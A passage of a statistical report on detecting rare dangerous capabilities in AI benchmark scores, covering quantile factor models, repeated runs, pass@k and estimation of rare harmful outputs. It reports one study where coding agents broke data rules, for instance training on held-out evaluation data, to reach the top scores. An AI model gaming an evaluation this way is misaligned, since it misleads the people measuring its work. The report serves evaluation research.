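The factor is about as easy to recover at the 0.95 level as at 0.90, even though the quantile estimates are less accurate, because the factor's effect grows faster than the noise between those levels. For normal errors, the noise formula gives a ratio of the spread factor's effect to the noise of 0.50 at the 0.75 level, 0.75 at 0.90 and 0.78 at 0.95. At 0.99, the ratio would fall to 0.62.

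These results are encouraging for factors that change the spread, but they provide little evidence about a capability with a 2% success rate. Even at the 0.95 level, only five scores lie above the quantile in a table of 100 tasks and 100 models, and ten in the larger table. The spread factor is also visible at moderate levels, while the capability has little effect below 0.98.

Researchers have gone further into the tail with financial data. Chen (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Conditional Factor Models*, estimated factors at nine levels from 0.01 to 0.99, using monthly returns for 12,813 American stocks between 1968 and 2014. The method differs from QFA because it uses 36 known characteristics of each stock:

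1. For each month, run a quantile regression of the stocks' returns on their characteristics.
2. Collect the coefficients from all the months in a table.
3. Apply PCA to that table to find the factors.

In the simplest version, each month's regression has 37 coefficients, including the constant, so the method pools tail information from all the stocks in a month instead of estimating a separate loading for each one. This pooling matters most at the extreme quantile levels.

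The factors estimated at those levels differed greatly from the factors behind the average returns. In the simplest version, the ten factors behind the averages explained 56% of the variation in the ten median factors, but only 23% at the 0.99 level and 9% at the 0.01 level. Some of that difference could be real, but noisier estimates at the extremes would produce the same pattern.

The number of factors is also hard to interpret. Chen's simplest version had one factor at every level from 0.1 to 0.9, five at 0.95 and 0.99, and even more at 0.01. Chen suggests that the extra factors may come from wrongly assuming that the characteristics have linear effects. Two versions with more flexible effects had two factors at every level. Liu found the opposite pattern in American macroeconomic data, with four to six factors at the central levels and only one or two at 0.1 and 0.9. A change in the number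 of factors near the top of the distribution may therefore reflect the method as much as the data.

Chen's approach could suit AI benchmarks if analysts described each task by features such as its subject and how long it takes a person. They would regress each model's scores on these features at a high quantile level and look for factors in the coefficients. A capability that helps on all tasks would show up in the constant term. The theory requires many tasks but not many models, which is convenient because building 1,000 tasks is easier than finding 1,000 different AI models.

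The number of tasks still matters a lot. In one of Chen's simulations, with ten columns, the mean squared error of the factors at the 0.75 level was 112 with 50 rows, 0.99 with 100 and 0.05 with 500. At the median, it fell only from 0.18 with 50 rows to 0.01 with 500. Some of the difference arose because the higher level had an extra factor to estimate. But with 50 rows, each column also had only about 12 observations above its 0.75-quantile, and the regression had seven coefficients. A regression at the 0.99 level would need 1,250 rows to have as many observations above the quantile.

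### Few tasks

If the capability in the running example worked on only five of the 100 tasks, the table would contain about five boosted scores among 10,000. About 90% of the capable models would have no boosted score.

Factor analysis depends on scores that vary together, so it needs the same model to succeed on at least two tasks. At a 2% success rate, if the capability can help on only five tasks, 0.4% of the capable models would succeed on two or more, so probably none of the fifty would. If it can help on all 100 tasks, about 60% would. Reducing the number of tasks therefore makes the capability harder to detect than the drop in total boosted scores suggests.

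A capability that works on few tasks but succeeds every time is much easier to find. If it added 50 points in every run on five tasks, the size of its signal would be 25 × √(5 × 100), or about 560. PCA's threshold in this table is 100, so PCA on the ordinary scores would detect it easily.

The standard theory does not cover even this easy case, because if only five tasks ever respond, adding more tasks drives the average squared loading to zero. Chen and Feng's condition also fails, because it averages over tasks.

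Liu states the requirement in terms of leverage, a measure of how much a single row, here a task, contributes to a factor. With one factor, a task's leverage is its squared loading divided by the sum of all squared loadings. The theory requires every task's leverage to approach zero as the table grows. If five tasks respond equally and the rest not at all, each of the five has a leverage of 1/5, however large the table becomes.

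The easiest remedy is to choose more tasks that the capability is likely to affect. Chen and Feng quote an argument from asset pricing that a factor's strength is a property of the set of assets an analyst studies, not of the factor itself. Similarly, a hacking capability may be a weak factor in a general benchmark and a strong one in a set of 1,000 hacking tasks. This remedy works only if the analyst already suspects which tasks the capability affects.

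Other methods assume that most loadings are zero, which suits a capability confined to a few tasks. The ones Chen and Feng mention estimate factors in average scores, so they would help detect a capability that produces reliable success on a few tasks, but not one that produces only rare success.

### Few models

The theory also requires a factor to vary among many models. In the running example, half of the models have the capability. If only 10% had it, PCA on the scores would need about 1,200 tasks and 1,200 models instead of 500 of each. If only 1% had it, PCA would need about 10,000 of each, including about 100 models with the capability.

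Under the theory, a capability that only one model has cannot be a factor. The standard scaling sets the average squared factor value across models to 1. If all the other models have a value of zero, the capable model must have a value of √*T*, where *T* is the number of models. This value is 10 for 100 models and 100 for 10,000. The proofs for QFA and UFA require all factor values to stay below a fixed bound, so they exclude this case.

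There is also a practical reason. A factor that is nonzero for only one model adds one loading for each task, and each loading has only one score to fit. The factor can therefore match that model's scores perfectly, as it could for any model in the table, whether the scores come from a capability or from chance. No other model's scores can confirm the pattern.

Pooling the quantile levels does not solve this problem. UFA can combine weak evidence from several levels, but all that evidence comes from the same column of scores, and the one capable model remains an outlier at every level.

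This limitation matters because a dangerous capability first appears in a single model. By the time half the models in a table have it, developers and testers have probably learned of it in other ways.

A simpler method works better when only one model has the capability. In the running example, an ordinary run scores above 60 about once in 740 attempts. An analyst could run each model once on each of 100 tasks and flag any model with three or more scores above 60. With 99 ordinary models, the chance of any false alarm is about 4%, and the chance of flagging the one capable model is about 35%. With 300 tasks and a threshold of five such scores, the chance of flagging the capable model rises to about 75%, and the chance of a false alarm falls below 1%.

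This test needs no factors or loadings, but the analyst must know how ordinary runs score on each task. In the running example, all the tasks are equally hard, so one cutoff works for every task. On a real benchmark, the analyst would have to set a cutoff for each task from the other models' scores, adjusting for differences in those models' general ability. Factor analysis could help with that adjustment even when it cannot detect the capability.

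## Do AI benchmark scores meet the assumptions?

The proofs behind QFA and UFA assume continuous scores, large tables and nearly independent errors. No published study appears to have applied these or other quantile factor models to AI scores. Applications so far, including Park and Oh's, use economic, financial and climate data. So we have to judge how well the methods would suit AI benchmarks by comparing their assumptions with score tables that researchers collected for other purposes.

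In the closest existing work, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 0.98-quantile of scores across models with a given amount of computing power. Their method has no hidden factors. They preferred a high quantile to the maximum partly to prevent a single lucky model from setting the frontier, whereas an analyst looking for an upper-tail capability wants to keep isolated successes.

### Pass/fail scores

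Many benchmarks record only whether a run passed (1) or failed (0). The distribution of such a score depends only on the success rate, which is also the mean. The quantiles therefore contain no information that the mean lacks, and any one quantile contains much less than the mean does.

| Success rate | Mean | 0.50-quantile | 0.97-quantile | 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
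| 2% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.99-quantile shows only whether the success rate is above 1%, so it has the same value for a model that passes 2% of the time as for one that passes 60%. Calculating every quantile would show the level at which the value jumps from 0 to 1, but that level is one minus the mean, or 0.98 for the model with a 2% success rate.

Pass/fail scores can also leave the expected check loss without a unique minimum. Suppose the success rate is 2% and τ is 0.98. Raising the prediction from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.98 in the 2% of runs that pass and raises it by 0.02 in the 98% that fail. Each change averages 0.0196 per run, so they cancel, and every prediction between 0 and 1 has the same expected loss. The proofs rule this out by assuming a positive density of scores around the quantile, but a pass/fail score has no density anywhere.

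PCA can still work on pass/fail scores, and a high pass mark helps it find rare successes. Suppose a run in the running example passes if it scores above 60. Ordinary models then pass 0.13% of their runs and capable models 2.1%. According to the threshold formula, adjusted for the unequal noise, PCA would start to work on these results at about 210 tasks and 210 models, compared with 500 of each on the full scores. The pass mark helps because it removes the ordinary variation between 20 and 40 points, which is only noise for this purpose. But a capable model would pass only four or five of 210 tasks, so the estimate is optimistic.

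Factor models designed for pass/fail data are a better choice than PCA or QFA. They describe how the probability of a pass depends on the factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits such a model to language models' results on individual questions and interprets the factors as quantitative reasoning, everyday procedural knowledge and resistance to common misconceptions. A rare capability could in principle appear as another factor if enough models had it and it raised their pass rates on enough questions.

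### Ties, ceilings and floors

Graded scores can have similar but milder problems. A rubric with ten equally weighted criteria allows only 11 different scores, so many runs tie and the quantiles change in steps of a tenth.

The three theories differ in how much smoothness they require. Chen and colleagues assume a continuous density that stays above a positive number on every bounded range. Taken literally, this excludes any percentage score, since no run can score below 0 or above 100. Liu requires a positive density only within a fixed distance of the quantile. Chen and Feng require the quantile to rise strictly with τ, which ties prevent, and their theory for confidence intervals requires a density with at least 16 continuous derivatives. A limited range does not necessarily prevent UFA from recovering the factor, since it does so in Chen and Feng's experiment, where the simulated scores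 in every cell have a lower and an upper limit.

The limits matter when many runs reach them. If the maximum score in the running example were 60, most of the boosted runs would score exactly 60. A capable model's 0.99-quantile would fall from 80 to 60, and its lead over an ordinary model would fall from 27 points to 7. The boosted runs would still be visible, but a capability that added 50 points would look much like one that added 30. At the lower limit, if a task is so hard that nearly every run scores zero, moderate quantiles are zero for every model and contain no information about the factors.

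Economists have a standard way to handle ties. In *Quantiles for Counts* (2005), José Machado and João Santos Silva add a random number between 0 and 1 to each count, which makes the data continuous. A run that completed 22 steps gets a value between 22 and 23, and rounding down recovers the original count. They repeat this with new random numbers and average the estimates, so the final estimate depends less on any one draw.

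Adding noise works well for a count with a wide range, such as the number of steps completed out of 32. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.29 steps. It breaks the ties and gives the check loss a unique minimum. But the density jumps at each whole number, so the smoothness conditions for confidence intervals still fail.

Adding noise cannot recover information missing from the scores. Two runs that both completed all 32 steps end up in a random order, even if one of them could have gone much further. With pass/fail scores, the noise does more harm than good. At a success rate of 2%, the noise has a variance of 0.083, more than four times the score's variance of 0.0196. The 0.99-quantile of the noisy score varies smoothly with the success rate, from 1.50 at 2% to 1.67 at 3%, but the success rate is the mean score, so the quantile is only an indirect measure of the mean.

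### Averages over many questions

Benchmarks often report the average result on hundreds of pass/fail questions. This average is nearly continuous. For example, 250 questions allow 251 scores. But averaging removes the tail that the quantile methods are supposed to analyse.

Suppose each score in the running example were an average over 250 tasks. By the central limit theorem, these averages would be close to normally distributed. They would have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 0.63 for the ordinary models, and a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 0.77 for the capable models. The 0.99-quantiles would be 31.5 and 32.8, respectively.

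| Gap between capable and ordinary models | At the median | At the 0.99-quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 0.3 | 26.7 |
| Averages over 250 tasks | 1.0 | 1.3 |

When benchmark scores are averages, the capability raises every quantile by about the same amount, as a small general improvement would, so quantile methods would add almost nothing to PCA. This applies to all the factor studies of AI benchmarks described earlier, because they used averages.

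Averaging several runs of the same task has the same effect. It helps PCA by reducing noise, but a quantile method needs the separate runs.

### Scores that keep the tail

The most suitable scores measure how far a single run got. For example, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network counts how many of 32 steps a run completed. A run that completed all 32 scores clearly higher than one that stopped at 22, whereas a pass/fail score would treat a run that stopped at step 31 the same as one that stopped at the first.

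Graded rubrics also work if they have enough levels. The *SaaS-Bench* scores mentioned earlier, for example, differed widely between runs of the same model. Haznitrama and colleagues use a formula instead of a rubric in one of their tests, in which a model searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens. The score is

(tokens found ÷ tokens required) × (1 − avoidable errors ÷ valid guesses).

A model that finds six of eight tokens and makes 10 avoidable errors in 40 valid guesses scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56. In three runs with the same setup on the easier picture version, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.38, so the score can show large differences between runs. Gemini 3 Pro got the maximum score of 1.00 in all three runs, so its quantiles are all equal. On the harder version, its mean fell to 0.79 and its standard deviation rose to 0.24.

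The time a model takes to solve a task is continuous and has no ceiling on quality, since a better model can always be faster. News coverage of AISI's hardest network range, for instance, emphasised that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in five hours. The analyst would look at low quantiles of solution times, because faster solutions are better. If a model solves a task in 2% of runs, the 0.01-quantile of its times is the median time of its successful runs. Quantiles above 0.02 are unknown, because a failed run shows only that a solution would have taken longer than the time limit. Quantile methods still work below that level, but the mean time is undefined without an assumption about the failures.

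Finer-grained scores do not guarantee that a capability will show up in the highest scores, because the score also has to rise sharply when the capability works. If a rubric gives most of its points for routine work, a run that makes a dangerous breakthrough may score only slightly higher than one that does the routine work well but fails.

### The size of available tables

QFA's accuracy depends on the smaller dimension of the table, and most AI score tables are large in only one dimension.

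| Source | Tasks (or series) | Models (or periods) | Smaller dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, simulations | 50–500 | 50–500 | 50–500 |
| Chen and Feng, simulations | 50–150 | 50–150 | 50–150 |
| Chen and colleagues, climate data | 441 | 102 | 102 |
| Liu, monthly economic data | 121 | 720 | 121 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | 156 | 10 |
| Kearns | 19 | 4,395 | 19 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 44 | 60 | 44 |

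None of the three AI tables is as large in both dimensions as the smallest simulated table. Kearns's table has far more models than any simulation but only 19 groups of questions, so each model's factor value would depend on just 19 scores. Chen and Feng's theory also assumes that the two dimensions grow together, but Kearns's table has 231 models for every group of questions. Tables with separate runs tend to have more tasks than models. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, for example, has 100 tasks but only seven models.

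Tables of answers to individual questions are much larger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses the answers of 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, each on thousands of questions. The first table's smaller dimension is 349, which is larger than in most of the simulations. But each answer is either right or wrong, so a quantile method offers no advantage. The public tables that are large enough hold mostly pass/fail results, and the public tables with graded results from separate runs cover few models.

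Even a graded table with 349 models would average only 3.5 scores per task above the 0.99-quantile, short of the ten suggested earlier.

Missing cells reduce the usable size further. In Krakauer's collection, more than half of the cells were empty. An analyst can leave empty cells out of the total check loss, but the proofs for QFA and UFA assume a complete table. Liu dropped every economic series with missing observations from the main analysis and, in a later extension, filled one-month gaps by interpolating between the adjacent months. Models have no natural order as months do, so interpolating between them would make little sense. The pass/fail method in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* allows for missing cells.

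Why scores are missing matters more than how many are missing. If developers publish a score only when it is in the top half of what their models achieve, the 0.98-quantile of the published scores is the 0.99-quantile of all the scores. Models from developers who publish more selectively would appear to have a higher upper tail of scores. No factor method can correct this without information about how developers chose which scores to publish.

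### How dependent errors reduce accuracy

The original theory of QFA assumes that errors in different cells are independent once the factors are known. AI models may violate this assumption because many share a base model or training data, and developers train some models on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Two such models may both do unexpectedly well on the same task.

Liu replaces independence with a weaker requirement, the concentration condition. The analyst applies any bounded function *g<sub>it</sub>* to the error in each cell and adds up the results over the table. The sum must then stay close to its expected value:

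P(|Σ (*g<sub>it</sub>*(ε<sub>*it*</sub>) − E[*g<sub>it</sub>*(ε<sub>*it*</sub>)])| ≥ *x*) ≤ 2 exp(−*x*² / (*C<sub>D</sub>* Σ *c<sub>it</sub>*²)).

Here *c<sub>it</sub>* is the range of *g<sub>it</sub>*, and the probabilities are conditional on the factors. The dependence constant *C<sub>D</sub>* measures how far the errors depart from independence. It is 1/2 when they are independent and larger when they move together.

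For example, suppose an analyst counts the scores above their medians in a table of 10,000 cells. The expected count is 5,000, and every *c<sub>it</sub>* is 1 because each cell contributes 0 or 1. With independent errors, the chance that the count is off by 200 or more is at most 0.07%. If *C<sub>D</sub>* is 5, the same 0.07% bound holds only for a count that is off by about 630 or more.

Under this condition, Liu proves that the typical error in the QFA estimates is proportional to

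√*C<sub>D</sub>* / min(√*N*, √*T*).

Suppose a table has 100 models, in ten families of ten, and at least 100 tasks. In the worst case, all members of a family have exactly the same error on every task. *C<sub>D</sub>* is then half the family size, or 5, and the bound on the estimation error is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as with 100 independent models. This is the same bound as for ten independent models. To reduce it to the bound for 100 independent models, the analyst would need 1,000 models in families of ten and at least 1,000 tasks.

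Liu also proves that no estimator can improve on this rate in the worst case. If each family grows in proportion to the table, so that there are always ten families however many models the analyst adds, no method can guarantee that the error shrinks to zero.

Maimon and colleagues use 60 models from 24 families, an average of 2.5 per family. If the families were equal in size and the models in each family had identical errors, the estimation error would be about 1.6 times as large as with 60 independent models. The increase would be larger for a leaderboard full of modified versions of a few popular base models.

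Dependence between errors can also create false factors. In one set of Liu's simulations, each column's errors had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the column before. With 200 rows and 200 columns, the rule for counting factors found an average of 2.58 factors at the median, when the true number was two. A family of models with shared quirks could produce an extra factor that an analyst might mistake for a new capability. However, a shared influence that shifts the chosen quantile of all of a model's errors, as in Liu's earlier example of a factor that PCA can't detect, is a real omitted factor, and the concentration condition excludes it.

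### How dependent errors mislead confidence intervals

Moderate dependence does less damage to the estimates. With a correlation of 0.8 between successive columns, Liu's average factor count in 200 by 200 tables was still 2.95 at the 0.25 level, where the true number was three. But under the same correlation, the 95% confidence intervals for the loadings contained the true value only 59% of the time. Larger tables did not help, because the standard error formula leaves out the dependence at any size.

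In a table of AI scores, successive columns could be successive versions of one model with similar errors, which would make the intervals for the tasks' loadings too narrow. Dependence between tasks (the rows), for example because several use the same software project, mainly affects the intervals for the models' factor values. In Liu's simulations with correlated rows, the coverage of those intervals fell to about 81% at the 0.25 level.

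Liu provides corrected standard errors, which raised the coverage for the loadings from 59% to between 84% and 89%. The correction for dependent columns relies on their order in time. For AI models, an analyst would need a version based on known model families, but developers do not always disclose which models are related.

The problem occurs in economic data as well as in simulations. Liu tested two standard collections of American macroeconomic series and found significant correlation over time in the errors of 40% to 90% of the series, depending on the collection and the quantile level. Allowing for dependence typically made the factors' standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large at the 0.1 and 0.9 levels. The correction was smaller at the central levels, and in one collection it reduced the standard errors there, though Liu suspects that the estimation itself caused part of that reduction.

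### How dependent are AI models' errors?

Errors can be independent even between related models. If two copies of a model attempt a task separately, and each succeeds at random in 2% of its runs, one copy's success does not make the other's more likely. The copies share only lasting strengths or weaknesses on that task. In the running example, the boosted runs are random, so model families would create no dependence between errors. But on a multiple-choice test where the software records each model's most probable answer, the results involve no chance, and two copies would make identical errors.

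Studies find that language models often fail on the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports substantial agreement between models even when both are wrong, and more agreement between models that are accurate or share characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. An analyst therefore cannot rely on company names to identify independent models.

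In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds signs of shared confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models on graduate-level science questions, but its sample of 46 questions is too small to be conclusive.

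These figures overstate the problem for factor analysis. Two models that both answer a question wrong score zero whether or not they choose the same option, so agreement on wrong options adds nothing to the correlation between their scores. Much of that correlation comes from question difficulty, which a factor model can account for. Only the dependence left after removing the factors affects *C<sub>D</sub>*.

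*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) provides a rough way to separate the two. The study tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. On false claims, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. A second type of classifier gave 0.42 and 0.35. The difficulty of the claims affects both kinds of pair, so the difference of 0.07 to 0.10 is a better guide to what models in the same family share beyond difficulty.

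If errors had a correlation of 0.07 to 0.10 within families of ten models and none between families, the standard error of an average over models would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as large as if the models were independent. This increase is moderate, far below the worst case of 3.2 times and slightly below what Liu found for factors in the tails of the economic data. But Gorbett and colleagues measured errors on simple claims, and rare successes on long tasks could be either more or less dependent than those errors.

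An analyst could reduce the dependence by keeping only one model from each family, but this would leave a smaller table. The analyst could instead include the families in the statistical model. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for hundreds of models on twelve benchmarks by giving each family its own hidden skills, which grow with model size and training data. A quantile version would need enough high scores in each family to estimate those skills in the upper tail.

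## Does running each task many times work better?

Economists usually have one observation per cell because they can't rerun events such as a stock-market crash. AI evaluators can run the same model on the same task many times, which gives each cell its own success rate, quantiles and best run. They can then measure rare successes directly instead of inferring them from other cells.

### Averaging the runs

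The simplest way to use *K* runs per cell is to average them, which divides the standard deviation of the luck by √*K*. In the running example, PCA on single runs has a signal of 50 and a threshold of about 112. Averaging lowers the threshold to 112/√*K*, which reaches 50 at about five runs per cell, or 50,000 runs in total. With single runs, PCA would need a table of 500 tasks and 500 models, which takes 250,000 runs.

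Five runs per cell barely reach the threshold. With *K* runs per cell, where *K* is above five, the squared correlation between the estimated and true factor values is approximately 1 − 5/*K*, or 0.5 with ten runs and 0.9 with fifty.

Averaging repeated runs removes luck but not a model's lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. Suppose models' true averages on each task still differ with a standard deviation of 5 points after accounting for the factors. This variation alone puts the threshold at 5 × 10 = 50, so PCA would not pass it however many times each task was run. The analyst would need more tasks or more models.

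Lasting differences between tasks can be large. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time, and 83 never. The number of successes per task in the first four runs had a correlation of 0.92 with the number in the last four. But eight failures don't show that the agent can't solve a task. If it had a 2% chance of success on each run, it would still fail all eight 85% of the time.

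### Factor analysis of each cell's best runs

With repeated runs, the analyst can also replace each cell's mean with one of three suitable statistics that describe its upper tail, and then apply PCA to the new table.

The exceedance rate is the share of runs that score above a cutoff. If the true rate is *p*, the estimate has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *K*).

The τ-quantile of the cell's own runs can be estimated without choosing a cutoff. Its standard error is approximately the quantile noise for a single run, √(τ(1 − τ)) / *g*, divided by √*K*. In the running example, with 1,000 runs in a cell, the 0.99-quantile has a standard error of about 4 points for a capable model and 1 point for an ordinary one, and the two models' quantiles are 27 points apart. With far fewer runs, the estimate depends on the top one or two scores, as it did with single runs.

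The third statistic is the best score from *k* runs. One run scores at or below *y* with probability *F*(*y*), so all *k* runs do with probability *F*(*y*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The median best score is therefore the 0.5<sup>1/*k*</sup>-quantile of single-run scores. For 50 runs, this is the 0.986-quantile.

The next table compares two of these statistics with the mean in the running example. Each entry is half the gap between capable and ordinary models, divided by the noise per cell. With 100 tasks and 100 models, PCA needs a ratio above 0.1.

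| Runs per cell | Mean | Share of runs above 60 | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The noise is larger for capable models, and allowing for this would lower the figures in the last two columns by up to about a quarter. Both tail statistics would still perform much better than the mean at 10 and 50 runs. Unlike the mean, they also show that the difference comes from the best runs.

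In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) graded many runs per cell, which is rare. They asked coding agents to improve a working program that predicts flight delays. The score is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, measured on a million flights that the agents never saw. They ran each of six pairings of an agent and a language model 52 times.

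The researchers checked the programs and found that ten of the 312 runs (about 3%) broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on examples reserved for evaluation. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Without them, the best score fell from 0.829 to 0.770, but the spread between the six average scores barely changed. The highest scores therefore came mostly from rule-breaking rather than better modelling, and this was hardly detectable from the averages.

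Repeated runs also let the analyst estimate the factors from half of the runs in each cell and check whether the same pattern appears in the other half. Luck differs between the halves, so a pattern that recurs reflects something lasting about the models or tasks.

### Why models of joint extremes do not fit

Statisticians have models for extremes that occur together, such as floods at several points on a river. A common measure is the probability that one variable is extreme when another is. If this probability approaches a value above zero as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter, the variables have tail dependence.

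AI runs on separate tasks have no natural pairing, unlike flood levels, which the same storm raises at every point. A model's third run on one task is no more related to its third run on another task than to its fourth run on that other task. If the runs are independent, a capable model in the running example has boosted scores on both of two chosen runs only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02).

Across models, high scores on different tasks are weakly linked. A score above 60 on one task suggests that the model has the capability, which raises the chance of a score above 60 on another task from 1.1% to 2.0%. This conditional chance falls to 1.0% with a cutoff of 80 and 0.3% with a cutoff of 90. It approaches zero as the cutoff rises, so a statistical model of joint extremes would show no tail dependence. But the capability raises the probability of success on both tasks, and a factor analysis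 of exceedance rates can detect that shared increase.

These models would suit scores that come from the same run. In a long simulated attack, for example, early luck can improve the results of many later steps.

### How many runs a rare success takes

If a model succeeds in a share *p* of independent runs, the chance of at least one success in *K* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. For a 95% chance, *K* must be about 3/*p*. By the same calculation, if all *K* runs fail, the analyst can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*K*.

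| Success rate | Runs for a 50% chance of a success | Runs for a 95% chance | Runs for ten expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 149 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 69,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column applies the earlier rule of ten, for an analyst who wants to measure the rate as well as detect it.

These figures assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If an automatic grader wrongly passes one failed run in 1,000, 10,000 runs will produce about ten false successes, as many as a real success rate of 0.1% would. An evaluator looking for rare successes therefore has to inspect each run that passes, which is manageable because there are few of them.

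### Success over many attempts

AI researchers often report pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a single task with success rate *p*, it is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

At a success rate of 2%, pass@10 is 18% and pass@100 is 87%.

The obvious way to estimate pass@*k* is to put the observed success rate into this formula, but the result is too low on average. The standard unbiased estimator uses *K* runs with *c* successes:

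1 − C(*K* − *c*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. It is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success. With one success in 20 runs, a random set of five contains the success a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 25%. The obvious method gives 22.6%.

Retries can make a large difference. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues on 500 tasks, one coding agent had an average pass@1 of 34.4% and an average pass@5 of 52.9%. It would solve only 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts.

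On each task, the chance that all *k* attempts fail shrinks exponentially with *k*. The chance of at least one success, averaged over tasks, grows more slowly than this because the easy tasks are soon solved and further growth depends on tasks with success rates close to zero. These hard tasks produce the power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*.

For example, suppose every task has a success rate of 2%. Pass@49 is then 63%. If the success rates instead follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with parameters 1 and 49, the mean is still 2%, but the average pass@*k* is *k*/(49 + *k*). Pass@49 is then only 50%.

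The unbiased estimator works only if the analyst has at least *k* runs per task. For larger *k*, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) predicts pass@*k* by fitting a beta distribution to the success rates, using the number of successes and attempts on each task. Its predictions were closer to the results from 10,000 attempts per problem than those of earlier methods. One common method fits a straight line to pass@*k* on logarithmic scales. It treats the estimates for different values of *k* as independent, although they come from the same runs, and a line that fits small values of *k* may be wrong for large ones.

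Kazdan and colleagues also spend more attempts on the hardest problems. In their theoretical analysis, the ideal number of attempts is proportional to

√(*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>2*k*−1</sup>),

which is largest when *p* is 1/(2*k*). An analyst who wants to predict pass@1,000 should therefore concentrate on tasks with success rates near 0.05%. Tasks that the model solves a quarter of the time need very few attempts, because success within 1,000 is already certain for practical purposes.

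The method assumes that attempts are independent and that each task has a fixed success rate, so it does not cover an agent that learns from its failures. For tasks without a single success, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed distribution of success rates. If many of those tasks are impossible for the model, a beta distribution can overestimate how many it would solve with more attempts.

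### Estimating and forecasting rarer behaviour

Safety researchers face the same problem when a model almost always refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When one Llama model always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For an Olmo model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and its occasional errors could account for some of the increase.

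Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by a method called importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, and weight each answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the altered model).

The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original rate. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary repetition.

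*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of the altered one, and periodically moves effort towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. Both approaches use the model's internal workings, which outside evaluators often can't access. Importance sampling could also become unreliable for agents, because the weight for a long run is a product of thousands of ratios, so a few runs can dominate the average.

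Forecasting goes beyond the inputs that the evaluator has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how likely the worst of many thousands of requests is to produce a bad answer, when the evaluator has tested only a few hundred. Their method has four steps:

1. For each tested request, estimate the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
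2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in *n* would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the tails of many distributions take one of a few standard shapes. This implies that −log *p* for the top request in *n* falls as a power of *n*. Suppose the top request in 100 has a probability of one in a million, and the top request in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. On a base-10 scale, −log *p* falls from 6 to 4, or to 2/3 of its value. Multiplying by 2/3 again gives 2.67 for the top request in 10,000, which is a probability of 0.2%. Multiplying once more gives a probability of 1.7% for the top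 request in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They evaluated 100 to 1,000 requests and made forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. The simpler method underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

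Most of these tests used the probability of one specific answer, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But that test needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests, which would be very expensive with long agent runs.

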